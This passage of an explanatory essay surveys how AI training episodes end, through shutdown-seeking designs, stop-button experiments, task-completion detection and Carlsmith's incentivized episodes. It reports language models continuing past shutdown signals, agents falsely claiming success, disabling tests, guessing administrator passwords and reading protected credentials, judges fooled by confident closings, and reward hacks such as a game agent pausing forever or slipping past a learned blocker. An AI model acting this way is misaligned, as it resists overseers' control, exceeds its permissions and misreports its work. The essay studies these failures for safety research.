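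Deciding what counts as the episode's length is harder. In Thornley's formal model, the agent shuts down as soon as someone presses the button, so the press and the shutdown happen at the same moment. A laundry-folding robot may keep working after the press, so its episode could be measured to either moment. Suppose the owner presses the button at minute three, when the robot has folded three shirts, and the robot could ignore the press and fold seven more.

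If the length is the time until the press, obeying and ignoring the button both give a three-minute run. The robot can then compare them, and it prefers ten shirts to three, so POST would give it a positive reason to ignore the button. If the length is the time until the motors stop, the runs last three and ten minutes, and the robot has no preference between them. That is better, but the robot may still ignore the button some of the time, because it loses nothing by doing so. The design is safe only if the press itself cuts the power.

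In a grid, the round just ends and every way of measuring its length gives the same result, so training there wouldn't reveal which length an agent had learned to be neutral about. The shutdown timer had the same problem with elapsed time and the clock's reading. Neither measure covers a successor that keeps working after the robot has stopped.

### Making shutdown the goal

Martin, Everitt and Hutter's idealized agents seek their own death when every reward is negative. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose using that tendency. They would make it possible for an agent with dangerous abilities to reach its own off switch, and would offer other agents access to the switch in return for completed tasks.

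Conitzer develops this into what he calls a safety valve. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and if it can't manage that, its second goal is to be helpful. It works inside a deliberately weak sandbox, which is itself inside another sandbox that is as strong as the designers can make it. A simple, fast off switch is just outside the inner sandbox. For example, designers might set up a web page that shuts the system down when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web, or could talk a person into visiting a page, would use that ability to switch itself off.

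The trigger here is ability rather than bad behaviour. This matters because if an owner shuts the robot off only when it misbehaves, a robot whose goal is to be off has a reason to misbehave.

Conitzer gives a set of conditions under which developers who used this design would never create a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
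- Developers try out a system between those two levels, and finish evaluating it, before they try anything stronger.
- That system immediately breaks out and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop making stronger systems.

He regards these as strong assumptions. Designers may fail to foresee a dangerous ability, or abilities may jump past the intermediate level. The developers may also strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, which would defeat the purpose. He offers the design as an addition to other safeguards.

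The third condition needs the right kind of ending. Suppose the robot gets 100 points for being off by minute ten and one point for each shirt it folds. If it can press the switch at any time, it will fold ten shirts first, because that earns 110 points and switching off at once earns 100. Conitzer worries about what a powerful AI would do while it waited. Taking away two points for every minute the robot stays on would make it press the switch at once, because a minute of folding earns only one point.

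Pressing the switch also has to shut the AI down. If the AI can press it and keep running, Conitzer warns, it may gather resources to make sure the switch has worked. An AI whose goal is just to be off could achieve it by blowing up the world. He suggests making the goal "press the button and thereby shut down", which rules out both problems. Restarts are another difficulty, because a robot whose goal is to stay off has reason to break itself beyond repair if it knows its owner will switch it on again tomorrow.

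An AI might work inside the sandbox for years, until society depended on it, and then find the way out. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that a system will find either immediately or never. He also expects that designers can make it sensible for a weaker AI to give up after a short search and get on with its work.

### What language models do when told to stop

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research published the best-known experiment on language models in September 2025. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of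 runs.

The models had been told to do the maths but not to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers said the instruction applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said it took priority over every other instruction.

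Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that confusion explained much of this. In a July 2025 post, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they told three leading models that the way to let themselves be shut down was to keep asking for the next task. Resistance disappeared, even when they said that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the model, and that the model would be wiped. This is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, since being wiped is worse than being interrupted. Thorstad adds that the Palisade experiment covered a single task in which carrying on did no real harm. The results are good evidence that models given a task may carry on past a stop signal when the instructions conflict or are unclear, but weak evidence that they value staying on for its own sake.

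In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of ambiguity, whether a stop request comes from an operator or an attacker. They inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from the trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

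They also ran the first two sets without the signature check. In a third test, they planted a fake stop request in files and query results that the agent read during the command-line tasks, where the right response was to carry on. The results for those tasks were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
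| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed real requests most readily tended to obey fake ones too. Only DeepSeek was fairly good at both obeying real requests and rejecting fake ones. If anyone can imitate a stop signal, attackers can use it to end an episode, and a model that guards against this will sometimes ignore its operator.

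In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the request's signature and found it genuine. Kimi, for instance, verified one request but postponed stopping on the grounds that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Some of these failures are milder than they sound, because in 18.5% of the session failures that Biyani and colleagues classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but still chose "postpone".

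A few models treated the signal as a deadline. One request said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately. Kimi responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, this request had the highest failure rate of the six that Biyani and colleagues tried, at 21% on the programming tasks and 31% on the command-line tasks. An operator who mentions a limit to explain a stop may therefore cause the agent to rush to finish its work instead.

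The timing of the failures hints at what the models were protecting. A robot paid by the shirt has less to lose from a stop as the basket empties, while one paid only for an empty basket has the most to lose just before it finishes. On the programming tasks, failures rose from 0.3% in the earliest part of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and models claimed more often near the end that they were almost done. Both trends fit the robot paid only for an empty basket. On the command-line tasks, failures peaked near the middle at 4.5% and fell to 1.9% at the end, mainly because Qwen grew less suspicious of the requests. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model states don't establish why it acted. In just over half of the failures on the programming tasks, the model gave no reason.

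## Ending when the task is done

An episode that ends when the laundry basket is empty lasts about five minutes for five shirts and about twenty minutes for twenty, and nobody has to watch. With a stop button, the owner has to be there to press it. A ten-minute timer may stop the robot halfway through the laundry or leave it with time to spare.

The argument that this end rule is safe depends on a particular kind of goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible isn't a task in this sense, because every extra paperclip counts, wherever and whenever the AI makes it. Folding the shirts in one basket does seem to qualify. Once it had folded the last shirt, a robot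 with that goal would gain nothing from more time or a second machine, so it would have no reason to delay the end of the episode.

### Why the cauldron is never full enough

Arbital tests the definition on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose Mickey wants the job done by 1 pm and gives the broomstick this utility function:

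U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1 pm

U = 0 otherwise

Although this looks like a task, with only one cauldron, a 1 pm cutoff, and a highest possible score that a few buckets should reach, the broomstick can never be certain that it has succeeded. It maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full enough. By Cromwell's rule, which also caused trouble for the shutdown timer, that probability never reaches 1. The broomstick's camera may be faulty, or its memory of what it saw may be wrong.

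Suppose the broomstick is 99.9% sure after its first look, and each further round of pouring and checking removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Its confidence rises to 99.99%, then 99.999%, and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the utility function doesn't penalize effort. The broomstick therefore does best by fitting in as many rounds as it can before 1 pm, and getting more buckets or broomsticks if they would help.

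Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same story in a talk at Google. In the transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the broom keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares points out that the scoring function gives the broom no obvious reason to overfill the cauldron, since it doesn't award a point per bucket. The broom overfills it because it is maximizing its expected score.

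Asking the broomstick to fill the cauldron only to 90% doesn't solve this, because it still can't be certain that it has succeeded. Arbital's solution is to set a threshold for the probability as well, so that the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of getting the cauldron at least 90% full. A plan with a 99.9% chance is then no better than one with 95%, so the broomstick can carry out a plan that is good enough and stop, with no reason to look for a slightly better one.

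A laundry robot that must be as sure as possible that it has folded everything will look behind the sofa for socks, then look again. If it only has to be 95% sure, and one glance into the basket makes it 97% sure, it can stop.

### What the threshold leaves open

Arbital says only that this rule appears to work, and lists several things the rule doesn't exclude. Flooding the whole workshop also gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron, so the broomstick may choose that plan. Satisficing had the same weakness with the shutdown timer, where the robot didn't need a guard but might use one anyway.

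The rule also doesn't cover what the broomstick does after 1 pm. Filling the cauldron and then standing still has the same chance of success as filling it and then destroying the world, so both plans are acceptable. Mickey could make switching off part of the task, but he would then have to define "off". MIRI's transcript describes a broom that meets a loose definition of being suspended while a machine it has built keeps filling the cauldron.

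Limiting the main goal may not be enough either. If part of the broomstick's program tries to make its memory as efficient as possible, that part has its own open-ended goal and could keep using resources after the cauldron is full.

Another difficulty is when to apply the threshold. Suppose the laundry robot picks a plan with a 96% chance of success, but a shirt then falls behind the dryer and the chance drops to 80%. If the threshold applies only when the plan is chosen, the robot can leave the shirt there. If the threshold applies continuously, the robot has to retrieve the shirt, but it also has a reason to stand by the empty basket in case someone drops in a towel.

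The 95% is also the agent's own estimate. An overconfident robot will stop too early while following the rule perfectly.

### Who decides that the task is done

In Arbital's example, the utility function depends directly on the water in the cauldron. In a real system, something has to register that the task is complete and end the episode. It could be the agent itself, an automatic test or a person, and each can go wrong in several ways:

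| Who decides | A false finish | An end that doesn't come | A result that doesn't last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot declares that it has finished | It declares with shirts still in the basket | It empties the basket and keeps refolding | It finds a sock after declaring |
| A sensor registers an empty basket | It tips the shirts onto the floor | It leaves one sock in the basket | Someone drops in a towel |
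| The owner inspects the pile | It hides unfolded shirts at the bottom | It keeps asking for advice about sleeves | The owner finds creases the next day |

### The agent's own declaration

Designers often let the agent end its own run. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a language model controls a robot and ends the run by calling an End-Task tool. The researchers then compared the simulated world with what the task required, and found that the model was sometimes wrong about whether it had succeeded.

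*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes two errors that agents make. Premature termination is stopping before the required conditions hold, and a termination miss is continuing after producing the final answer.

In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 717 of the agents' closing summaries clearly claimed that the case was complete. Of these, 233 came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome, so a clear claim of completion was right about 68% of the time, far below Arbital's 95%. Many agents stopped before they reached the limit on actions, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in all 87 of its incomplete runs.

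*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) shows the opposite error in agents that act in a simulated physical world. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further movements, so it hadn't simply run out of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes.

How common each error is depends on the task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven multi-agent systems. Of the failures they identified, 12.4% were agents not recognizing when to stop and 6.2% were agents stopping too soon. These are shares of failures, not of runs, and most of the models were from the GPT-4 generation. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, 79% of unsuccessful runs ran out of time and 19% ended because the agent stopped early. In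 most of the timeouts the work was unfinished, so they aren't evidence that agents failed to notice they were done.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long agents continue after solving a task. They saved the code after every step of a coding agent's run and later tested each version. When Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small open model, solved a task from SWE-bench Verified, it typically continued for 16 steps after it first had a correct version, in a run of about 48 steps. Across their main tests, between 35% and 60% of a typical successful run came after the first correct version. The share was similar for newer commercial models, at 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

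Some of this work was justified, because the agents couldn't see the benchmark's tests and spent about half to two-thirds of the extra steps on their own checks. Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, but it solved only 44% of the tasks. Its first edit was correct in only about 36% of all runs, so it made sense for an agent with a 95% confidence threshold to keep checking.

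Besides taking extra time, continuing can ruin a correct solution. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted an incorrect one. Cim and colleagues calculate what a perfect stopping rule would save, but that rule would need test results the agent doesn't have.

### An automatic test

A test of the world's state doesn't rely on the agent's claim that the task is done, but it usually measures something slightly different from the task. For example, an empty basket is good evidence that the laundry is folded only if the robot has no easier way to empty the basket than folding what's in it.

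Designers must also choose whether to show the agent the test. A robot that can read the basket sensor knows when to stop, but it also knows what it has to trigger. Hiding the sensor makes it harder to aim at, but the robot may then carry on long after it has finished, as the coding agents did. Tests that agents write for themselves aren't a reliable substitute. Cim and colleagues cite research showing that such tests often accept incorrect code.

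An agent may also be able to change the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that some coding agents, faced with tasks they couldn't complete, disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. If an agent's episode ends when the tests pass, disabling them can end it before the task is done, just as moving a clock forward can end an episode with a time limit early.

When a task is too varied for a simple test, developers often use a second language model to judge whether the agent has succeeded. Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that such judges are poor at spotting false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records contradict it. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database shows no refund.

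Advani gave five judge models a mix of real and false successes from customer-service conversations. He scored each judge by how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 50%. No judge scored above 65% with any of the instructions he tried, even when given the full description of what the agent should have done. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success. When the agents wrote no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success instead.

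Simple statistical classifiers did much better, scoring 83% on the conversations and 95% on records of agents' actions in a set of phone-style apps. They learned which words or sequences of actions tend to accompany false success. But this data came from agents that had no chance to learn how to get past the classifiers. If a classifier's approval ended the episode and earned the reward, an agent in training could learn which words to avoid.

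### A human judge

Advani's results give some support to having another party check the work. In his airline and retail conversations, false success made up 45% and 47% of failures, or about one in ten of all runs. In the telecom conversations, it made up 3% of failures, or 15 cases in 4,050 runs. The simulated telecom customer could check independently whether the fix had worked, but Advani notes that one such domain isn't enough to establish that the checking caused the difference.

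A laundry robot's owner can likewise pick up a shirt to see whether it is folded. But people can judge only what they examine, so an agent that needs their approval can gain by making the work look better instead of doing it better, just as BoMAI could gain by winning over its operator.

Checking is also expensive once mistakes become rare. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied people who watched game-playing agents and blocked harmful moves, so that a program could learn to do the same. They estimate the time a person needs as

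time = time per observation × observations per mistake × mistakes needed as examples

In the game Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one mistake in every 166, so collecting 120 mistakes took about four hours. If the agent had made one mistake in every 100,000 observations, it would have taken 110 days. The same calculation applies to false claims of completion. If one in every hundred of the robot's claims is false and each inspection takes two minutes, the owner needs 400 hours to find 120 false claims.

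The designer also has to decide what happens when the owner is out. If silence counts as approval, the robot does best to finish carelessly while nobody is home. If silence counts as rejection, the robot has to keep working or waiting, and the episode may not end for days.

A similar choice is whether the owner can change the verdict later. If the verdict at minute ten is final, the robot has no reason to make folds that last until morning. If the owner can deduct points the next day, the episode in effect lasts until then, and the robot has a reason to fold properly but also to guard the pile overnight.

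### Rewards that make agents finish too early or never

How sure an agent needs to be before it declares success depends on what a mistake costs it. Suppose the laundry robot gets 10 points for correctly claiming that the basket is empty, loses F points for a false claim, and gets nothing if it makes no claim. If the claim is true with probability p, making it is worth

10p − F(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above F/(10 + F).

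| Points lost for a false claim | How sure the robot must be to gain by claiming |
|---|---|
| 0 | any chance at all |
| 10 | more than 50% |
| 190 | more than 95% |
| 9,990 | more than 99.9% |

The robot should claim success at once if there is no penalty for being wrong, but it may never be sure enough to claim it if the penalty is very large. With a penalty of 190 points, the robot breaks even at Arbital's 95%, but it still gains by becoming surer. An extra check that raises p by one percentage point raises its expected score by 2 points, so it should keep checking if taking longer loses it no points.

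If the robot instead loses one point a minute, it should stop checking when another minute would raise its confidence by less than half a percentage point. This penalty partly serves as a probability threshold, but it also gives the robot a reason to end the episode by any quick means, as earlier examples showed.

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every false claim. If the judge misses some, a robot that knows the basket is full can still gain by lying. With a penalty of 10 points, the judge must catch at least half of the false claims to remove that gain, but with a penalty of 190, catching one in twenty is enough.

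An agent can also confuse finishing the task with ending the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* describes this problem for agents that learn a reward for the final state from an expert's demonstrations. If most of the expected reward comes from the episode having ended, the agent may not distinguish the expert's ending from other endings. A laundry robot trained this way might fall over beside a full basket because that ends the episode too.

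A program called playfun played old Nintendo games by simulating many possible sequences of button presses and keeping those that raised certain numbers in the console's memory. It played Tetris very badly, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when its character was in danger, then resumed when it found a sequence that worked out well. Pausing was an ordinary move that kept the rule for ending the game from applying without changing the rule itself.

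The other case is an agent in *Trial without Error* that played Road Runner, a game in which a bird runs away from a coyote. Learning agents were already known to die on purpose in this game. Dying at the right moment on Level 1 makes the player repeat part of the level. An agent that hasn't yet mastered Level 2 earns more points this way than by moving on, so its reward favours never finishing Level 1.

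Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths with a program trained on a person's decisions about which moves to block. This worked at first, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This was presumably unlike anything in the blocking program's training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in those examples and retrained the program, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. The agent found the gap in the blocking program without any plan to deceive, because it kept trying things and the reward favoured whatever the program failed to block.

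Training examples can affect whether a language model stops early or carries on. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on example runs of different lengths. Models trained on the shortest runs gave up too soon, while those trained on the longest were best at recovering from setbacks but sometimes spoiled work that was already good enough. In one task, an agent would write a working script, notice a small formatting flaw and break the script while trying to fix it. In another, the model trained on the longest runs took nearly twice as many rounds as a model trained on shorter runs, but succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts rather than 5 of 8. Eight attempts are too few to say much about that task alone, but successful runs also became longer across the whole test set.

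### Tasks that the agent can't finish

If an episode can end only when the task is complete, an impossible task has no honest ending. If the shirt the robot needs is locked in a cupboard, for example, the robot can either keep trying or make the task look finished.

*Knowing When to Stop* studied this situation in coding agents, using eight configurations of leading models and 19,371 runs. When an obstacle required outside help, the agents had gathered enough evidence to recognize this in 98.6% of runs, yet 33.5% of runs still used up the whole budget. Some agents disabled tests, guessed administrator passwords, or read protected credentials. Every such action the researchers detected came after the agent had the evidence that it was stuck.

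The most effective remedy was a tool that let the model pass the problem to a person and made clear that it didn't have to complete the task. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the rate of undesired actions fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. This suggests that many of these agents carried on partly because they had no acceptable way to stop. The designer still has to make handing over less attractive than finishing, or the robot may call its owner whenever a sleeve gets tangled.

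The surrounding software can also decide when the agent stops. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small models whose search tools kept returning useless results. The models recognized that the results were useless but mostly kept searching, even when the researchers gave them a stopping rule or a running count of failures. They stopped in line with their own judgments when software counted those judgments and enforced the rule. Training that rewarded only correct final answers hadn't taught one such agent to stop, which makes sense if extra searches aren't penalized, because answering at the deadline then scores as well as answering early. The best number of failures to allow depends on how soon a tool is likely to recover, and the researchers chose their limit for tools that recovered after at most three failures.

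Developers can also combine end rules. Cim and colleagues let each coding agent submit its work when it considered the job done, but capped its run at 100 to 250 steps, depending on the model and the tasks. In Anthropic's web-design system, the second agent inspects the work. The cap stops an agent that never declares success, and the inspector can reject a false claim of success, provided the agent can't influence either.

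## Ending where the agent's actions stop affecting its reward

The laundry robot's timer, stop button or basket sensor can each signal the end of an episode before the robot's score is final. Another way to find the end is to ask when the agent's actions can no longer affect its reward. On this view, the end depends on cause and effect, so designers can be wrong about when it comes.

### What designers choose and what training responds to

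In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is the unit that designers choose, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user, and they usually give the reward at the end of it. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences. Training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about consequences after that period.

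The two often coincide, because designers tend to pick units that start with a fresh environment and have no obvious effect on each other. But Carlsmith leaves open whether the two coincide in any particular training process. The answer depends on whether training pushes a model to give up reward in one intuitive episode to get more in a later one.

The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training period, because each update to the model can depend only on what has already happened. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update depends on events in August, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long. It may be far shorter, because an update may depend on only a small part of what has happened.

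A short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee a short-term goal. Carlsmith imagines designers who train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and this goal might do just as well in training. He compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected for effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about what happens then.

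### Tracing the paths from action to reward

Ryan Carey, who worked out what a stop button is worth when designers have made a mistake, proposed a causal version in a comment on Carlsmith's text. He starts with everything that lies on a path

A ⇢ X ⇢ R

where A is one of the agent's actions, R is a reward, and an arrow means "affects, perhaps through other things". Each X is a mediator, a means by which the action affects the reward. The episode is then roughly the convex hull of the mediators, which is the smallest region without gaps or dents that contains them all. It covers a part of space as well as a stretch of time.

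Suppose a sensor counts the robot's folded shirts at minute ten. The path is

robot folds a shirt → shirt lies on the pile → sensor counts the pile → computer records the score

If nothing can change the score once it is recorded, the episode covers roughly the laundry room for ten minutes. The shirts may stay folded for weeks, but what happens to them after minute ten can't affect the reward.

Now suppose a customer also rates the work at eight the next morning, and a good rating adds five points. This creates a second path:

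robot folds a shirt → shirt lies on the pile overnight → customer looks at the pile → customer gives a rating → computer adds the points

The episode now lasts until eight in the morning. The timer can still stop the motors at minute ten, but it no longer ends the episode.

The difference affects what the robot does before minute ten. Suppose it has one minute left, and there is a 40% chance that the cat will knock the pile over in the night, which would lose the robot the five points. The robot can fold another shirt, which earns one point, or move the pile into a cupboard, which cuts the risk to 10% and so gains 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points on average. It should move the pile, and the customer would probably approve. But the robot could also gain by leaving a note that begs for a good rating, or by hiding a scorched shirt where the customer won't look until later. A designer who thought the episode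 ended at minute ten would have no reason to expect any of this.

A diagram of the paths also shows where a designer could cut them. BoMAI's sealed room is meant to cut every path that runs through the outside world. In the laundry room, a camera could photograph the pile at minute ten, and the customer could rate the photograph in the morning. The rating would arrive just as late, but the cat could no longer affect it, so the robot would gain nothing by protecting the pile afterwards. The note would still affect the rating if it appeared in the photograph.

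### Whether training passes the later reward back

An action's effect on a later reward lengthens the incentivized episode only if training uses that reward in a way that favours the action. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent, where the designers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives will average close to 10 points a day, while one that always takes will get 1. Even so, training over many days might not teach the agent to give, because it might not use the next day's reward to reinforce giving.

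Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar choice with different payoffs. At each step, their agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whenever the agent defects, it gets half a point more now and a whole point less at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent can't observe its previous choice, and the researchers set the discount to zero so that only the present reward should count. If the incentivized episode is one step, the agent should learn to defect.

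Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would increase the reward. A present incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. The incentive to cooperate is always present in this game, so the experiment shows which training methods reveal it.

With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, agents almost never learned to cooperate. Carlsmith's example helps explain why. After a generous day the agent chooses between 10 and 11 points, and after a selfish one between 0 and 1. Taking the extra point is better in both cases, and the update doesn't favour the earlier choice that led to the generous day.

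Carlsmith wasn't sure this settled the matter. An agent that can't tell which kind of day it is might expect fewer than 10 points, so getting 10 could reinforce giving. But a good day gives the same boost to whichever action the agent chooses, so with an algorithm like REINFORCE the boost should cancel out on average.

### How short-sighted agents learned to cooperate

Krueger and colleagues got a different result when they added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The individual learners still used REINFORCE with a discount of zero, but they often learned to cooperate when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

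Selection can do this because it compares learners after their earlier choices have had an effect. At measurement, a habitual cooperator gets 0 and a habitual defector gets −0.5, so the cooperator is more likely to survive even if neither learner looks ahead.

Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, and the selection process copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5, and it falls behind the cooperators. An agent's current policy is evidence of what it did at the previous step, so agents that cooperate now tend to be the ones benefiting from earlier cooperation.

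To test the two explanations separately, the researchers then replaced the selection process with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward. Agents learned to cooperate only if that total covered more than one step, which supports the longer-horizon explanation.

To test the correlation alone, they used Q-learning without any outer layer. Their version averages the rewards from each action and picks the action with the higher average, except that it chooses at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. While it mostly cooperates, a rare defection earns 0.5 and raises the average for defecting. If that average becomes the higher of the two, the agent starts to defect repeatedly, earns −0.5 each time after the first, and soon returns to cooperating. They still saw persistent cooperation in runs of 50,000 steps.

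This result required starting the agent with an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and setting its previous choice to "cooperate". Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a supposedly one-step learner can cooperate, but weak evidence that it is likely to.

A purely causal account of the episode has trouble explaining the Q-learning result. The algorithm credits the present action with a reward that the previous action made possible, and never passes a later reward back to the action that caused it. A designer who traced every effect of the agent's actions might still not predict this behaviour without studying how the algorithm learns.

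Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a different robot worked in each laundry room every day, no robot would benefit the next day from its own investment. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near its original level and kept the Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time. But with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

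Context swapping failed in a more complicated test, where a recommender had to predict which articles users would click on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often, so a recommender could also improve its score by making its audience more predictable. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way caused more change only when accuracy was above about 60%. The researchers think swapping didn't suit this test because the copies of the site diverged and required different behaviour.

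They call their simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and they built the drift into it. It supports their claim that an extra layer of selection can increase effects on readers without any change to the score, but it doesn't establish how much real news sites change their readers.

Carlsmith describes other ways training can favor agents for effects beyond what designers call an episode. Suppose designers let 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and keep whichever does best in the last game. An agent that can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one then has an advantage. Researchers who try many algorithms and keep the ones that work best apply a similar, weaker selection. Carlsmith expects that such outer layers of selection will often exert much less pressure than the direct updates.

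Language models are an example without an outer layer. Their basic training teaches them to predict the next token, but as Carlsmith understands it, with the usual architecture, training also rewards a model for work at one token that helps it predict later ones. If designers called each token an episode, they would wrongly conclude that training never encourages the model to prepare for later tokens.

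### Cases that are hard to classify

Carlsmith concedes that a precise definition of the incentivized episode "might get tricky". In one hard case, a longer-term goal earns more reward even over a short period. "As many coins as possible over all time" may be a simpler goal than "as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes", and pursuing it might leave the model more capacity for finding coins. Training would then favour the long-term goal, even though nothing after minute ten affected the updates. Carlsmith still says that this goal extends beyond the episode, because he defines the episode by the consequences that affect the updates.

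Another difficulty comes from overseers who reward what they expect to happen. A company that wants a model to maximize profit over a year can't wait for the results of many year-long episodes, but it can reward actions that seem likely to lead to profit. If the overseer's judgment is good enough, the model may do best by actually trying to make the company profitable.

Suppose a model acts at time 1 and its action brings in coins at time 5. Designers could count the coins and update the model at time 6. Or they could have a perfect forecaster predict the number at time 2 and make the same update at time 3. It seems odd to say that the episode lasts until time 5 only in the first case, when the model learns the same thing in both. Carlsmith leaves predictions out and counts only consequences that have already occurred when the update happens.

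This choice makes sense if the aim is to find out when tampering stops being useful. If an expert inspects the robot's pile at minute ten and scores it by predicting the morning rating, the robot has a reason to make folds that last. It has no reason to interfere with the customer afterwards, because its score is already final. But the robot may also learn to treat the morning result as a goal in itself, since that goal would earn high scores. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are noisier than results, so it is harder to tell which long-term goal they encourage. The expert might not notice whether the robot's goal is neat shirts or just customers who don't complain.

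A reader of Carlsmith's text objected to the definition, arguing that designers could reward behaviour, or patterns inside the model, that indicate concern for the distant future. This would pressure the model to have long-term goals even though no distant event affected any update. The reader concluded that we can know by definition which events create the incentives, but not which goals they incentivize, and suggested the name "incentivizing episode".

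The objection is a good reason not to take comfort in the phrase "no direct pressure". It is weaker against the causal account, which is about which events can affect a reward, not what the agent will come to want.

### What finding the end leaves undone

Tracing the paths from the agent's actions to its reward can reveal that an episode lasts until eight in the morning when its designers thought it lasted ten minutes. Because tracing doesn't switch anything off, the designers still need one device to make the score final and another to stop the robot.

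They also need to find all the paths. A missing arrow makes the episode look shorter than it is, and arrows are easy to miss in the physical world. Bird and Layzell had no reason to draw an arrow between their evolving circuit and the computers elsewhere in the laboratory until they found that the circuit was acting as a radio and picking up the computers' signals.

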